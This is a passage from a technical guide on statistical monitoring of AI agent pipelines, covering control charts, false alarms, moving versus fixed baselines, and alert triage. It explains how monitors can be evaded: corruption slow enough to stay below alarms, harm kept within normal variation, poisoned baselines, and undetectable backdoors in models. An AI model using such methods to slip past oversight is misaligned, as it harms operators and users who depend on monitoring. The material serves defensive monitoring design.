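| 4,650 days | 4 | 1 in 5 | 15 days |
| 18,250 days | 1 | 1 in 2 | 18 days |

If a fault lets through ten extra bad sessions a day, about 75 more of them would get through before the alarm under the strictest setting than under the loosest, but the shop would avoid 38 investigations of false alarms a year. The tradeoff is worse for smaller shifts. If the shift is only half a standard deviation, making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 18 days to the detection time, even with a chart designed for a shift of that size.

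### Correcting for many charts

The last row of the table is a simple correction for the number of charts. To get one false alarm a year in total, the shop gives each of its 50 charts an average run length of 50 years.

A shop might prefer a guarantee about precision itself, for example that on average at most 10% of the alarms it acts on are false. Statisticians call this average share the false discovery rate. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) proves that no procedure with a finite average run length can provide such a guarantee in every case. If nothing ever goes wrong and the shop acts on the first alarm, that alarm is false however long it took to arrive, so the false discovery rate is 100%.

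Their alternative, called error over patience, divides the false discovery rate by the expected length of monitoring. If the shop limits this ratio to 0.1/365 per day, the false discovery rate is at most 10% for any rule that makes the shop stop and act within a year on average. For a rule that takes ten years on average, the upper bound on the false discovery rate is 100%, which is no help.

The method runs one e-detector per chart to meet the limit. With 50 charts, a single chart's e-detector has to reach 50 × 3,650, or 182,500, for that chart to count as changed on its own. If the e-detectors for five charts have all reached a fifth of that, 36,500, the method reports all five. It therefore needs less evidence from each chart when a fault affects several. The charts need not be independent, but each e-detector must remain valid when the decision to stop draws on data from all the charts.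 In simulations with fixed change points, the method reported more true changes than an adjusted CUSUM, and reported them sooner.

### Requiring two signals

The shop could also wait until two signals raise an alarm. If two independent charts each give a false alarm every 465 days, their false alarms will fall within 30 days of each other only about once in ten years. For single sessions, requiring a second independent detector with the same error rates to flag the session too would leave 3.2 true alerts and 0.5 false ones a day, raising precision from 7.4% to 86%.

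The gain in precision depends almost entirely on the two detectors producing false alerts independently. They may not, because both may react to sessions that are unusual but harmless. If the second detector flags 30% of the first one's false alerts instead of 1%, about 15 false alerts a day remain, and precision is only 18%.

Real detectors overlap in what they flag. Abbasi and colleagues compared the sessions that AlignmentCheck flagged with Llama and with Claude, and found a kappa of 0.69, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of this agreement comes from both being right, but it is far too high to treat the two as independent. In Naagarajan and Streif's data, a detector based on activations caught 80 of 144 failures and one based on text caught 90. If the two were independent, 50 failures would be expected to be caught by both and 24 missed by both.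 The actual counts were 62 and 36. Requiring both detectors to flag a failure would have lowered the detection rate to 43%, from 56% for the activation detector alone and 63% for the text detector alone.

Customers affect all charts of ordinary traffic. A Christmas sale can change the number of blocks, the share of refunds and the length of sessions in the same week, so three alarms at once may have one harmless cause. A better pair is a traffic chart and a set of fixed test inputs, because customers don't affect the test inputs. The two can still fail together if, for example, the same faulty code writes both logs.

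Waiting for two alarms also rules out faults that affect only one signal. A broken filter, for example, may change the number of blocks without much affecting refunds. The shop could therefore investigate every alarm but give priority to those that a second signal supports. It could also add up the evidence across signals instead of counting alarms. Halme and Koivunen describe a method that runs a CUSUM on each stream and raises one alarm when the total of the sums passes a threshold. It can detect a moderate change in several streams that is too small to set off an alarm on any one of them, even if the change reaches them at different times.

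### A cheap check followed by a costly one

A second check can be limited to the cases the first one flags. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that decides whether Claude Code may carry out an action without asking the user. A model first gives a quick yes-or-no verdict, leaning towards blocking. If the verdict is to block, the model reviews the same information again, this time reasoning step by step.

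Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had allowed, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data:

| Stage | Harmless calls blocked | Unauthorised actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

If one action in 1,000 were unauthorised, the second check would raise precision from about 1% to 17%. However, it also lets through some unauthorised actions that the quick check caught, and it cannot recover any that the quick check missed. The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it is based on only 52 unauthorised actions, but adding a second check would be expected to increase misses. A weak second check could discard many correct alarms. The judging model that Dubey tested, for example, caught only about 55% of failures.

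The system also limits the disruption from false alarms. When it blocks an action, it tells the agent why, and the agent can try a safer approach in the same session. The system stops and involves a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* similarly proposes "waiting-time policies" for rare attacks instead of a response to every signal.

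The shop can arrange its charts the same way. An alarm on a simple daily count could trigger a second check, either a larger set of test inputs or a judging model's review of 500 recent sessions. A person would step in only if that check also found something.

### Matching alerts to the staff available

People who see many false alarms begin to ignore true ones. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, the later journal version of Axelsson's argument, cites research on power stations, factories and ships. That research suggests that most operators lose faith in an alarm system well before half of its alarms are false. Axelsson knew of no such experiments in computer security.

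*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved or rejected the agent's actions. Once in each session, an approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used the result to support a product decision, and the testers weren't protecting their own files. They were also busy with other work, unlike a security analyst whose job is to read alerts. Still, the decline over a session is a good reason to keep the shop's list of alerts short.

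Naagarajan and Streif recommend choosing the threshold by the number of alerts that staff can handle. If one employee has two hours a day and each alert takes ten minutes, the shop can examine 12 alerts a day. That allows a false-positive rate of about 12/5,000, or 0.24%. The shop can score a few weeks of recent sessions and set the threshold at the score that 0.24% of them exceed. It should then plant some known attacks to see how many it still detects. If it detects very few, it needs a better detector or more staff.

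By the same reasoning, a team with *K* charts and time to handle *A* false alarms a year needs an average run length of 365*K*/*A* days per chart. For 50 charts and one false alarm a month, that is about 1,500 days. A team with only six charts could use the lower CUSUM threshold of 4 and still have only about 13 false alarms a year. Dropping charts that nobody would act on therefore allows lower thresholds on the rest, which shortens their detection delay.

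Some operators rank the day's sessions and read the 12 most suspicious. This fixes the workload, but it doesn't show the size of an attack, since the list has 12 entries whether attackers hijacked five sessions or 500. The shop should also chart how many sessions exceed a fixed threshold. With the detector from the first example, that count is normally about 54, with a standard deviation of about 7. If the number of hijacked sessions rose from five to 50, the count would rise to about 90. That would be a clear alarm on any chart, even though more than half of the individual alerts would still be false.

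A monitor can review many sessions and still raise few alerts. According to AINews, a news site, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviewed tens of millions of sessions in about five months and sent roughly 1,000 to human reviewers, or about seven a day. Many of those came from deliberate tests by OpenAI staff. People can keep up with that volume, but it doesn't measure how many real problems the monitor missed.

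### What to do after an alarm

When only one alarm in 40 is true, the shop needs a routine that rules out harmless causes quickly, starting with the easiest checks. The shop should first save the relevant logs and settings and confirm that the data behind the alarm are correct.

The next step is to check the release log, the suppliers' announcements and the sales calendar for changes near the start date estimated from the CUSUM, though a match doesn't rule out an attack.

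If no known change explains the alarm, the shop can compare slices of traffic, such as sessions handled by different servers, filter versions or tools. A drop confined to one server points to that server, while a drop across all servers suggests something they share. Some slices will look odd by chance, so the shop needs a Bonferroni correction here too, which for 20 slices means testing each at the 0.25% level instead of 5%.

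Rerunning the fixed test inputs helps separate a change in the pipeline from a change in the customers. Suppose the test inputs give abnormal results in 90% of real compromises but only 1% of false alarms. After the chart's alarm, the odds of a compromise are 1 to 39. An abnormal result multiplies those odds by 90, which makes a compromise about 70% likely. A normal result lowers the probability to about 0.3%. But 90% would be far too high if the attacker can recognise the test inputs, or if the fault affects only a few customers.

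Staff should then read some sessions drawn at random from the slice that changed. If a tenth of the sessions in the slice are faulty, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of containing at least one. If only 1% are faulty, it takes about 300 sessions to reach the same confidence, so narrowing the slice first saves a lot of reading. Mixing in sessions from before the alarm and a few known-bad ones, all unlabeled, keeps reviewers from finding fault merely because they expect to, and shows how often they miss a real problem.

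If the evidence still suggests a compromise, the shop should restore a trusted version of the pipeline and check that its fingerprint matches the approved one. Restoring one part at a time shows which part was responsible, because the signal should return to normal when the faulty part is gone. If customers are losing money, this is too slow, and the shop should restore everything at once or switch off the refund tool before it finishes investigating. Restoring the code does not remove a false note from the agent's memory or make stolen credentials safe, so the shop may also have to restore the memory and replace the credentials.

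The last step is to reset the chart, either to zero after a false alarm or to a head-start value after a repair. The shop should record the cause of every alarm, including the harmless ones. If a third of the false alarms come from sales, for example, adding sales to the model that predicts the daily count will remove many of them without raising any threshold.

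## Choosing between a fixed and a moving baseline

Resetting a chart after an alarm leaves its baseline unchanged, which makes sense only if the pipeline should still behave as it did when the shop set that baseline. But agents often change for good reasons, such as storing new facts in memory, gaining tools or receiving new models. Suppose a new order-tracking tool leaves fewer customers angry, so fewer messages are abusive and the daily count of blocks falls permanently from 100 to 80. With a fixed baseline, the shop's Shewhart chart would then give a needless alarm about every six days.

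A moving baseline, which the shop re-estimates continually from recent data, solves this problem. If it covers the last 30 days, 80 blocks a day will count as normal within a month. But the same would happen if the count had fallen because somebody had disabled a fifth of the filter.

Learning can also go wrong without an attacker. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes a medical-advice agent that learned from past satisfaction scores. Users gave very low scores to emergency warnings that proved unnecessary, so the agent came to favour reassurance. Patients it wrongly reassured often had no chance to leave a score. A moving baseline would come to treat this change as normal, just as it would a useful change.

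### A simulation of agents that learn

In *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt compared the two kinds of baseline on five simulated agents that learned from each other. Each agent used GPT-4o-mini to answer questions from its own memory. Forty of the 50 questions had permanent answers, and the answers to the other 10 sometimes changed. Each agent began with a different fifth of the answers, and at every step it asked another agent five questions and could store the replies. Agents that did not replace old answers soon got only about 20% of the changing questions right, so the agents had to keep learning to remain useful.

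To chart the whole group, the researchers reduced its answers to one number per time step. They turned each agent's answers into embeddings and placed every agent at every time step on a line, with similar agents close together. They then compared the group's positions at each pair of time steps and placed the time steps on a second line. The chart shows each time step's position on this second line, so two time steps have similar numbers if the group as a whole answered similarly.

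The fixed baseline covered steps 100 to 300. After step 300, the monitored number drifted below its early average and repeatedly crossed the lower limit, although nobody had tampered with the agents. With a moving baseline of the latest 200 steps, the number stayed mostly within the limits.

The researchers then made one agent give a planted phrase instead of its real answer up to 75% of the time. When the agent switched abruptly, the number jumped outside the moving limits. The other agents' accuracy fell sharply but partly recovered. When the agent changed gradually, the limits moved along with the number and the chart raised few alarms. The others' accuracy declined slowly and settled at a lower level, so the gradual change, which the chart mostly missed, did more lasting damage.

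To check that this was not chance, the researchers ran 100 simulations each with no corruption, fast corruption and slow corruption. Slow corruption, which took eight times as long to reach the same peak, caused fewer alarms than fast corruption whether the limits were two, three or five standard deviations from the mean. At five, its results were almost the same as with no corruption.

A simple proxy replaced the language model in these repeated runs because hundreds of simulations with a real model would have cost too much. The proxy returned the stored answer if a memory search found one and a "don't know" response otherwise. If the search found the planted phrase, the proxy repeated it 80% of the time, about as often as the real model had. In a direct comparison, the proxy and the model had nearly identical accuracy. But the real model's instructions were to return whatever answer was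 stored, so neither version shows how agents that check the information they receive would behave.

Helm and colleagues also used the proxy to simulate networks of up to 100,000 agents. In one setting, 100 corrupted agents among 100,000 spread the phrase to 57% of the others without increasing the number of alarms. In another, with fewer questions, a single corrupted agent spread it to all the others, but the alarm rate rose by 40% to 80% in networks of 1,000 or more agents. A moving baseline can therefore detect slow corruption in some cases.

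The researchers calculated the lines on all these charts in hindsight, from the complete record of each run. A live monitor would have to fix the lines using an early reference period, and an adversary active in that period could influence them.

### How a moving baseline absorbs a lasting change

Suppose the shop uses a 30-day moving baseline and its count falls from 100 to 80, with a daily standard deviation of 10 before and after. The table shows what happens on average to the shop's Shewhart chart:

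| Days since the fall that are in the baseline | Baseline mean | Lower limit | Chance of an alarm that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 70 | 16% |
| 5 | 96.7 | 59 | 2% |
| 10 | 93.3 | 52 | 0.3% |
| 15 | 90 | 48 | 0.1% |
| 30 | 80 | 50 | 0.3% |

The chance of an alarm drops quickly because the new days lower the baseline mean and, until they fill the baseline, widen the limits. After 30 days, the baseline contains only new days, and the chart gives alarms exactly as often as it did before the fall. The chance of at least one alarm in those 30 days is about 40%, compared with 99% for a fixed baseline.

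Helm and colleagues prove that, with a moving baseline of *w* observations, a lasting shift can raise the chance of an alarm above the false alarm rate only during the first *w* observations after the shift. The proof assumes that observations are independent and that the change shifts them all by the same amount. A longer baseline gives the chart more time to detect a change but also prolongs the false alarms after a legitimate change.

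A CUSUM, which adds up small deviations, also has this problem if it measures them from a moving baseline, because the deviations shrink as the baseline catches up. Suppose the count falls by 10 blocks. With a fixed baseline, the shop's usual CUSUM gains an average of 5 a day until it passes its threshold of 50. With a 30-day moving baseline, the daily gain shrinks to zero over 15 days and then turns negative. The total gain averages only about 40, so the CUSUM raises an alarm only if random variation pushes it past 50.

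With a moving baseline, the CUSUM may miss a gradual change because the sum never builds up. If a filter becomes outdated and the number of blocks per day falls by one every 20 days, the moving baseline is always less than one block above the current level. The CUSUM would give alarms only slightly more often than usual, even after two years, when the count would be down to about 64 per day. With a fixed baseline, it would probably give an alarm within five months, but it would do the same for a harmless decline of that size.

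### What the theorems prove

*Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* proves, as its main theorem, that an adversary who controls enough of the agents can shift the charted number by a chosen amount, up to a cap, for any length of moving baseline and any alarm threshold. If the corruption is slow enough, the chance of an alarm at each step stays as close as desired to the ordinary false alarm rate.

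The theorem assumes that:

- healthy values are independent, come from one distribution and are rarely extreme;
- the average shift is proportional to the number of corrupted answers, up to some total;
- the shift becomes more predictable as the number of corrupted agents grows;
- a low rate of corruption moves the signal only in small steps.

The cap comes from the second assumption. The theorem covers shifts up to half the average shift that the permitted number of corrupted answers is guaranteed to produce. It does not establish whether larger shifts would go undetected.

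These conditions are demanding. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that the healthy values in their own simulations were not independent draws from one distribution, and they do not derive the other conditions from the behaviour of real agents. The theorem therefore explains the simulated results but does not strictly cover them. It also does not guarantee that the monitor will raise no alarms, because ordinary false alarms continue. Someone who investigates one by comparing current sessions with those from launch might discover the corruption by luck.

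A second theorem combines this weakness with a weakness of fixed baselines. If a legitimate change shifts a signal by more than the distance to the control limit, most later values will typically fall outside the limits. The proof does not establish the theorem's other claim, that fixed baselines detect adversarial drift, and small enough changes can go undetected with a fixed baseline too.

The authors conjecture, but have not proved, that no monitor can both tolerate all legitimate learning and detect every adversary. A simple argument supports this for a chart of a single number. If learning and corruption produce the same sequence of values, no rule that uses only those values can tell them apart. But an operator can also consult the release log, inspect the agent's memory and ask it questions with known answers. The authors expect the tradeoff to persist even with this information, but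 leave the question open.

*WATCH* (2025) uses extra information of this kind. It adapts to mild changes in a system's inputs but raises an alarm if the relation between inputs and correct outcomes changes. The shop could use this method only where it eventually learns the correct outcome, such as whether a refund was fraudulent.

### Running two baselines side by side

The shop could keep both baselines. An alarm on both charts would suggest a sudden change, while an alarm on only the fixed chart would suggest a gradual change or one that happened long ago.

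*MOSS* (Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how the retailer Target uses two baselines to monitor its product recommendations. Every four hours, a judging model scores a sample of recommendations from 1 to 10. To find abrupt changes, the software compares the latest average with the past 7 days and issues a warning if they differ by 1.5 points. To find gradual ones, it compares the past 7 days with the past 30 and issues a warning if they differ by 1 point. The team chose these thresholds by judgement and has not yet measured the detection delay or false alarm rate, so the system shows that using two baselines is practical but not how well it works. Target should also keep one of the baselines fixed, because both now move and a slow enough decline would never open a large gap between them.

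A monitoring system can also try to keep bad data out of a moving baseline. Disease surveillance systems often leave the two days before the current day out of the baseline, so that the start of an outbreak does not raise it. Tokars, Burkom and colleagues (2009) followed this practice in *Enhancing Time-Series Detection Algorithms for Automated Biosurveillance* but did not test its effect. They did find that extending the baseline from 7 to 28 days raised the detection of extra cases in emergency departments from 54% to 65%, with the same number of alerts. These were single-day increases, so the result provides little evidence about gradual changes.

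Another proposal, from *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026), is to exclude suspicious events from the baseline until somebody has resolved them. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026) tested a related safeguard on data from industrial control systems. One detector had an AUROC of 0.848 with a fixed baseline, 0.709 with a moving one and 0.920 with a moving one that the safeguard could freeze. Two other detectors did best with a fixed baseline, so the safeguard is not a general solution.

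These safeguards work only if something looks suspicious. *ConfGuard* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that schedule machine maintenance, and tests it against attackers who falsify sensor readings to cause false alarms. The attackers succeeded in 14% of healthy periods when they did not try to hide, but in 64% when they kept each change within the range that the monitor accepted. Each accepted reading was added to the monitor's history and shifted its baseline.

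*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studies attackers who can add data to a baseline but not alter what is already there. If the baseline averages all past data, the amount an attacker must add grows exponentially with the distance they want to move it. If it uses only a fixed number of recent points, the amount grows only in proportion to that distance. However, if the attacker controls only a small share of the traffic, there is a strict limit on how far they can move the baseline. This limit would help the shop against a few dishonest customers, but not against someone who controls the filter, because every session passes through it.

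### Resetting only at approved changes

An operator could keep the baseline fixed between releases and reset it only after someone approves a change. Gradual corruption between releases would show up as a departure from the approved behaviour. But a series of approved changes, each reasonable by itself, can add up to a large decline.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated this danger in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. A manufacturer repeatedly proposed updates to a diagnostic classifier. To win approval, an update had to improve sensitivity (the share of true cases detected) or specificity without reducing the other by more than 5 percentage points. The policies differed in which earlier versions they compared each update with:

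| Compared with | Final sensitivity when proposals steadily worsened | Final sensitivity when proposals improved and worsened in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Latest approved version | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| First version only | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| All approved versions | 0.778 | 0.799 |

The first version had a sensitivity of 0.788 in one simulation and 0.697 in the other. Comparing updates only with the latest version let quality decline gradually. Comparing them only with the first version became too lenient once the classifier improved, because later updates could lose most of the gain. Comparing them with every approved version avoided both problems, but this policy also used stricter statistical tests than the other two.

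These results support checking each of the shop's releases against all earlier approved ones, but they come from simulated classifiers and a mostly constant population. When the researchers let the relative quality of the versions change over time, even the stricter policy approved bad updates. A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), explains that the statistical guarantees of such policies require data from an unchanging distribution.

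Approved resets also leave little time to collect a baseline. A team that releases an update every month will never have the recommended 100 days of data from one version. It can shorten the wait by running old requests through the new version before release. Agents that learn during every session may have no release to approve, so the team would have to approve the contents of their memory at regular intervals instead.

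### Comparing the agent with a frozen copy

A frozen reference copy preserves the pipeline as it was at launch, including its model, instructions, tools and memory. The shop sends the same inputs to the copy and the live pipeline and charts the difference between their responses. The chart can show corruption of the live pipeline because corruption, unlike a change in customers, doesn't affect the copy.

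Some experiments support frozen references. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) scored agents whose use of tools gradually changed. The signal from a score based on the agents' recent history faded as the changed behaviour filled that history, while the signal from a score based on a frozen reference persisted. *Who Drifted* tested the use of a fixed set of human-scored items to check a judging model. When one version of Gemini silently replaced another as the judge, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the system that the judge was monitoring. Neither result shows how a frozen copy of a complete agent would perform against an attacker who knows about it.

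The copy has to include the agent's memory. In an experiment from *Layered Mutability* (2026), researchers edited an agent's description of itself, let it accumulate 50 memory items and then restored the original description. The agent's behaviour stayed almost as far from its original behaviour as it had been before the restoration, probably because the memories remained. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes regularly checking an agent's working memory against an unchangeable record of past events. This would help an operator find false entries, provided the record was accurate.

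A frozen copy becomes outdated, like the simulated agents that did not update their memories. Its answers will differ from the live agent's for good reasons whenever prices, products or policies change. The shop should therefore use the copy as a fixed baseline mainly for requests whose correct handling should stay the same, such as an attempt to obtain another customer's address. A copy of a rented model also lasts only as long as the supplier keeps that version available.

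### Limiting total movement since launch

The shop could let its baseline move but limit how far it can move from its starting value. For example, it could investigate whenever the 30-day average of blocks differs from the launch average by more than 15. Chance would almost never cause such a gap, because the standard error of the difference is about 2 blocks. The filter that is slowly becoming outdated would reach the limit after about ten months, whereas a moving baseline alone might never reveal the problem.

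*Multiscale detection of practically significant changes in a gradually varying time series* (Bastian and Dette, 2025) provides a statistical basis for such limits. It describes a test for whether a changing mean has ever been more than a chosen distance, Δ, from its early average. The test compares that average with the averages of later periods of many different lengths, so it can find both short, large departures and long, smaller ones. The mean can move gradually or jump, and neighbouring observations can depend on each other to some extent. The paper's example is global temperature, where Δ could be the 1.5°C in the Paris Agreement.

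The test analyses a completed series, so daily use would require a correction for repeated testing. The operator must also choose Δ. Measuring total movement has mathematical support, but there is no direct evidence that such limits protect agent pipelines from slow corruption.

When a signal reaches its limit, someone has to decide whether the change was legitimate, for example by comparing a sample of current sessions with some from launch. If it was, the shop can approve a new starting point, but it should keep the original record so that repeated approvals do not hide a long decline. A narrow limit will require frequent reviews of an agent that is learning normally. With a limit of 15, the filter could block up to 15 fewer bad sessions a day without triggering a review.

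## How much harm can stay below the alarm threshold

Harm can continue for a long time without an alarm even with a fixed baseline, which, unlike a moving one, does not absorb a lasting change. The harm may shift the signal only slightly compared with its normal variation, or not at all. For the count of blocks, the shop can work out roughly how many bad sessions would get through before an alarm.

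### Why small changes take so long to detect

By Halme and Koivunen's formula, the shortest possible average delay is about ln(γ)/I, where γ is the average run length and I is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new distribution and the old. This divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of a value's likelihood under the new distribution to its likelihood under the old, averaged over values from the new distribution.

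*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula in terms of evidence. After a change, each observation adds I units of evidence on average, and a chart with an average run length of γ needs about ln(γ) units to raise an alarm. The paper estimates that its signal for when a language model starts hallucinating adds 3.5 units per token, which in theory is enough to detect the change within a token or two.

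The shop's count gives far less evidence of a small fault. If the filter fails for 1% of traffic, the mean falls from 100 blocks a day to 99, or by 0.1 standard deviations. This makes I equal to 0.1²/2, or 0.005 units a day. The formula then gives a delay of ln(465)/0.005, or 1,228 days. That cannot be right, because even a healthy pipeline produces a false alarm every 465 days on average.

The formula fails here because it assumes that the change stays the same size as γ becomes very large. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) studies an adversary who knows γ and makes a smaller change when γ is larger. The paper proves that the delay then depends on γI. If γI is large, the delay is about ln(γI)/I. If γI is close to zero, the delay is about γ, so a real alarm takes about as long as a false one.

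For a fall of one standard deviation, γI is about 232, and the original formula's detection delay of 12 days is close to the CUSUM's actual 10.4. For the 1% failure, γI is only 2.3. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2025) gives an exact formula, which yields a delay of about 159 days for a CUSUM that detects only decreases and is designed for exactly this change.

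The shop's own CUSUM is slower because its allowance of 0.5 suits larger changes. A standard approximation for the average time to an alarm from one of its two sums is

(e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²),

where Δ is the shift in that sum's direction minus the allowance, and b is the threshold plus 1.166. With a threshold of 5, the sum for decreases takes about 415 days and the sum for increases about 2,260. Since either can set off the alarm, the average is 1/(1/415 + 1/2,260), or about 350 days. The same calculation with no change gives 469 days, close to the published 465.

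An alarm that comes after 350 days is of little use when false alarms come every 465 days. On any given day, an alarm is only about 1.3 times as likely with the fault as without it, so it barely changes the odds that the filter is failing.

The shop could switch to the 159-day design, which would take about 16 days instead of 10 to detect a fall of one standard deviation. The main problem would then be the baseline, because with 100 days of data its standard error is about one block, as large as the change itself.

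Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, extend the delay bound to cases like this, where the operator knows only that the healthy distribution belongs to some family. The delay then depends on the distance from the new distribution to the nearest member of that family. If the shop accepts any mean between 98 and 102 as healthy, a fall from 100 to 99 leaves that distance at zero, and no amount of data will distinguish it from normal behaviour.

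### The most harm before an alarm

Small faults do less harm each day but last longer. The table combines run lengths from JMP and the textbook chapter on CUSUM with the calculation for the 1% failure. It assumes that every session the filter should have blocked is truly bad:

| Share of traffic the filter misses | Extra bad sessions a day | Average delay | Bad sessions before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
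| 1% | 1 | 350 days | 350 |
| 2.5% | 2.5 | 139 | 350 |
| 5% | 5 | 38 | 190 |
| 10% | 10 | 10.4 | 104 |
| 20% | 20 | 4.0 | 80 |

By the same approximation, the average total never exceeds about 400, whatever the size of the fault, so the shop can use this figure without guessing how cautious an attacker will be. Some attacks would do more harm than this average, and the figure assumes a correct baseline and a lasting change of constant size.

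A better design could reduce the total, but under the exact formula, even a one-sided CUSUM designed for the true size of the fault would let through up to about 165 bad sessions on average. The shop does not know that size in advance, so it can't count on keeping the total that low.

Ramtin and colleagues define damage as the size of the change multiplied by the delay, and prove that the maximum damage grows in proportion to √γ. Making false alarms 100 times rarer therefore allows about ten times as much damage. As found earlier, longer intervals between false alarms add little delay when the size of the change is fixed, but they allow much more damage when an adversary adapts the size to the chart.

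The result assumes that the operator redesigns the CUSUM for each size of change. With the shop's fixed allowance of 0.5, the harm grows faster as the threshold rises. Raising the threshold so that false alarms come every 4,650 days instead of every 465 would increase the largest average total from about 400 bad sessions to about 2,500.

### Why the hidden total grows with the square root of volume

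The random variation in a total grows more slowly than the total itself. If days are independent, the standard deviation of the blocks in *n* days is 9.9√*n*. One standard deviation is therefore about 10% of a day's blocks but only about 0.5% of a year's:

| Period | Expected blocks | Standard deviation | As a share of blocks | Two standard deviations, per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100 | 9.9 | 9.9% | 20 |
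| 30 days | 3,000 | 54 | 1.8% | 3.6 |
| 1 year | 36,500 | 189 | 0.52% | 1.0 |
| 4 years | 146,000 | 378 | 0.26% | 0.5 |

A fault that lets through one extra bad session a day lowers the year's total by 365, or almost two standard deviations. The shop might notice this by comparing annual totals, although the previous year's total also varies by chance. Over longer periods, more total harm can stay within the normal variation, but only at a lower daily rate.

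By the same arithmetic, a shop with 100 times the traffic has ten times the standard deviation, so ten times as many bad sessions can go unnoticed each day, although their share of all sessions is one-tenth as large.

Communication engineers have a similar result, called the square-root law. Bash, Goeckel and colleagues (2015), in *Hiding Information in Noise*, consider a sender who wants to reach a receiver by radio without a listener, called the warden, noticing the transmission. When the sender is silent, the total power the warden measures over *n* uses of the channel is proportional to *n* and varies by an amount proportional to √*n*. To go unnoticed, the sender must keep the total extra power within that variation, which limits the hidden message to a length proportional to √*n*.

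*Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (2012) proves the formal theorem for any secret code that the sender and receiver share. If the message's length grows faster than √*n*, then as *n* increases, either the warden almost certainly detects the message or the receiver cannot read it reliably.

In the shop, the operator is the warden and the harmful sessions are the message. The comparison supports keeping long records, but customers' habits can easily change by 1% in a year, and extra data does not average out a trend as it does independent noise. The square-root limit also applies to the number of harmful sessions rather than their cost, which could be $5 in one session and $5,000 in another.

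Bash and colleagues also note that a warden who does not know when a transmission might occur has to watch a longer period, which helps the sender. The shop is in the warden's position, since a fault can start on any day.

The law also holds only if the sender cannot imitate the noise. In steganography, which hides messages inside ordinary files such as images, a sender with a full statistical model of the files can hide a message whose length is proportional to *n*. A compromised component that writes the shop's logs would have a similar advantage, because it could report a normal count no matter how many sessions it let through.

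### Changes that leave a signal as it was

If a change does not affect a signal's distribution, I is zero, and the chart raises alarms only at its usual false-alarm rate. A lower threshold, a longer record or a cleverer analysis of the same data would not help detect the change.

An altered tool can create this situation. With postmark-mcp, every signal computed from the agent's text and tool calls had an I of zero.

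A backdoor with a rare trigger does not affect ordinary traffic or test inputs. Suppose the trigger is a random string of ten lowercase letters, and the shop sends 800 different strings a day for a year. Its chance of sending the trigger would be about two in a billion. Random testing can estimate how often a pipeline fails on typical inputs, but it provides almost no information about one particular input.

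### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

Some backdoors are impossible to find in practice, even for an expert who chooses the test inputs carefully. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove this for classifiers in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves it.

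The guarantee of undetectability depends on what the auditor can examine. A black-box auditor can only send inputs and read the outputs, while a white-box auditor receives the full model, including its weights and training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that white-box undetectability is strictly stronger than black-box undetectability, because a white-box auditor can run every test available to a black-box auditor.

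The black-box result applies to any classifier. It relies on digital signatures, which anyone with the public key can check but only the holder of the secret key can create. The altered model behaves like the original unless the input carries a valid signature. Without the secret key, it is computationally infeasible to find even one input on which the two models differ. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that secure signature schemes exist, a standard assumption in cryptography.

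The white-box backdoor changes only the random numbers used in training. No efficient algorithm can distinguish the resulting model from a clean one, provided that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, but this has been proved for only two simple kinds of network. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that these networks have a single layer and that their weights come from a known random distribution, which is not true of pre-trained models. A later extension to language models requires indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that is still impractical.

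*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) constructs white-box backdoors in networks with many layers. The guarantee that they are undetectable is statistical, so it holds however much computing power the auditor has.

An operator who rents a model usually has only black-box access, so the broader result is the relevant one. It applies most directly to the shop's filter, which is a classifier. If an outside company trained the filter dishonestly, the filter could block all 200 known-bad items and still pass any message the company had altered.

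The theorem does not cover the consequences of using the backdoor. A fraudster who gets past the filter still has to obtain a refund or send data somewhere, and the shop can record both. If fraudulent refunds are frequent enough, the refund chart may also change. The theorem therefore weakens the case for relying on inspection and test inputs, but not for monitoring what the pipeline does.

Goldwasser and colleagues also discuss ways to disable a backdoor without finding it. One is to have the trainer prove that the training followed the agreed procedure, with random numbers from a trusted source. This requires much more computation than ordinary training and does not suit a customer who is also paying for the trainer's expertise. Another is to train the model a little further, but they show that signature-based backdoors can survive this.

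A third option is to add random noise to each input, which can disrupt the small alteration that activates the backdoor. This works only if the operator knows how large the alteration can be. For text, the shop might have a second model reword messages before the filter reads them, but the analysis covers numerical noise and doesn't show that rewording would work.

### What control engineers found about informed attackers

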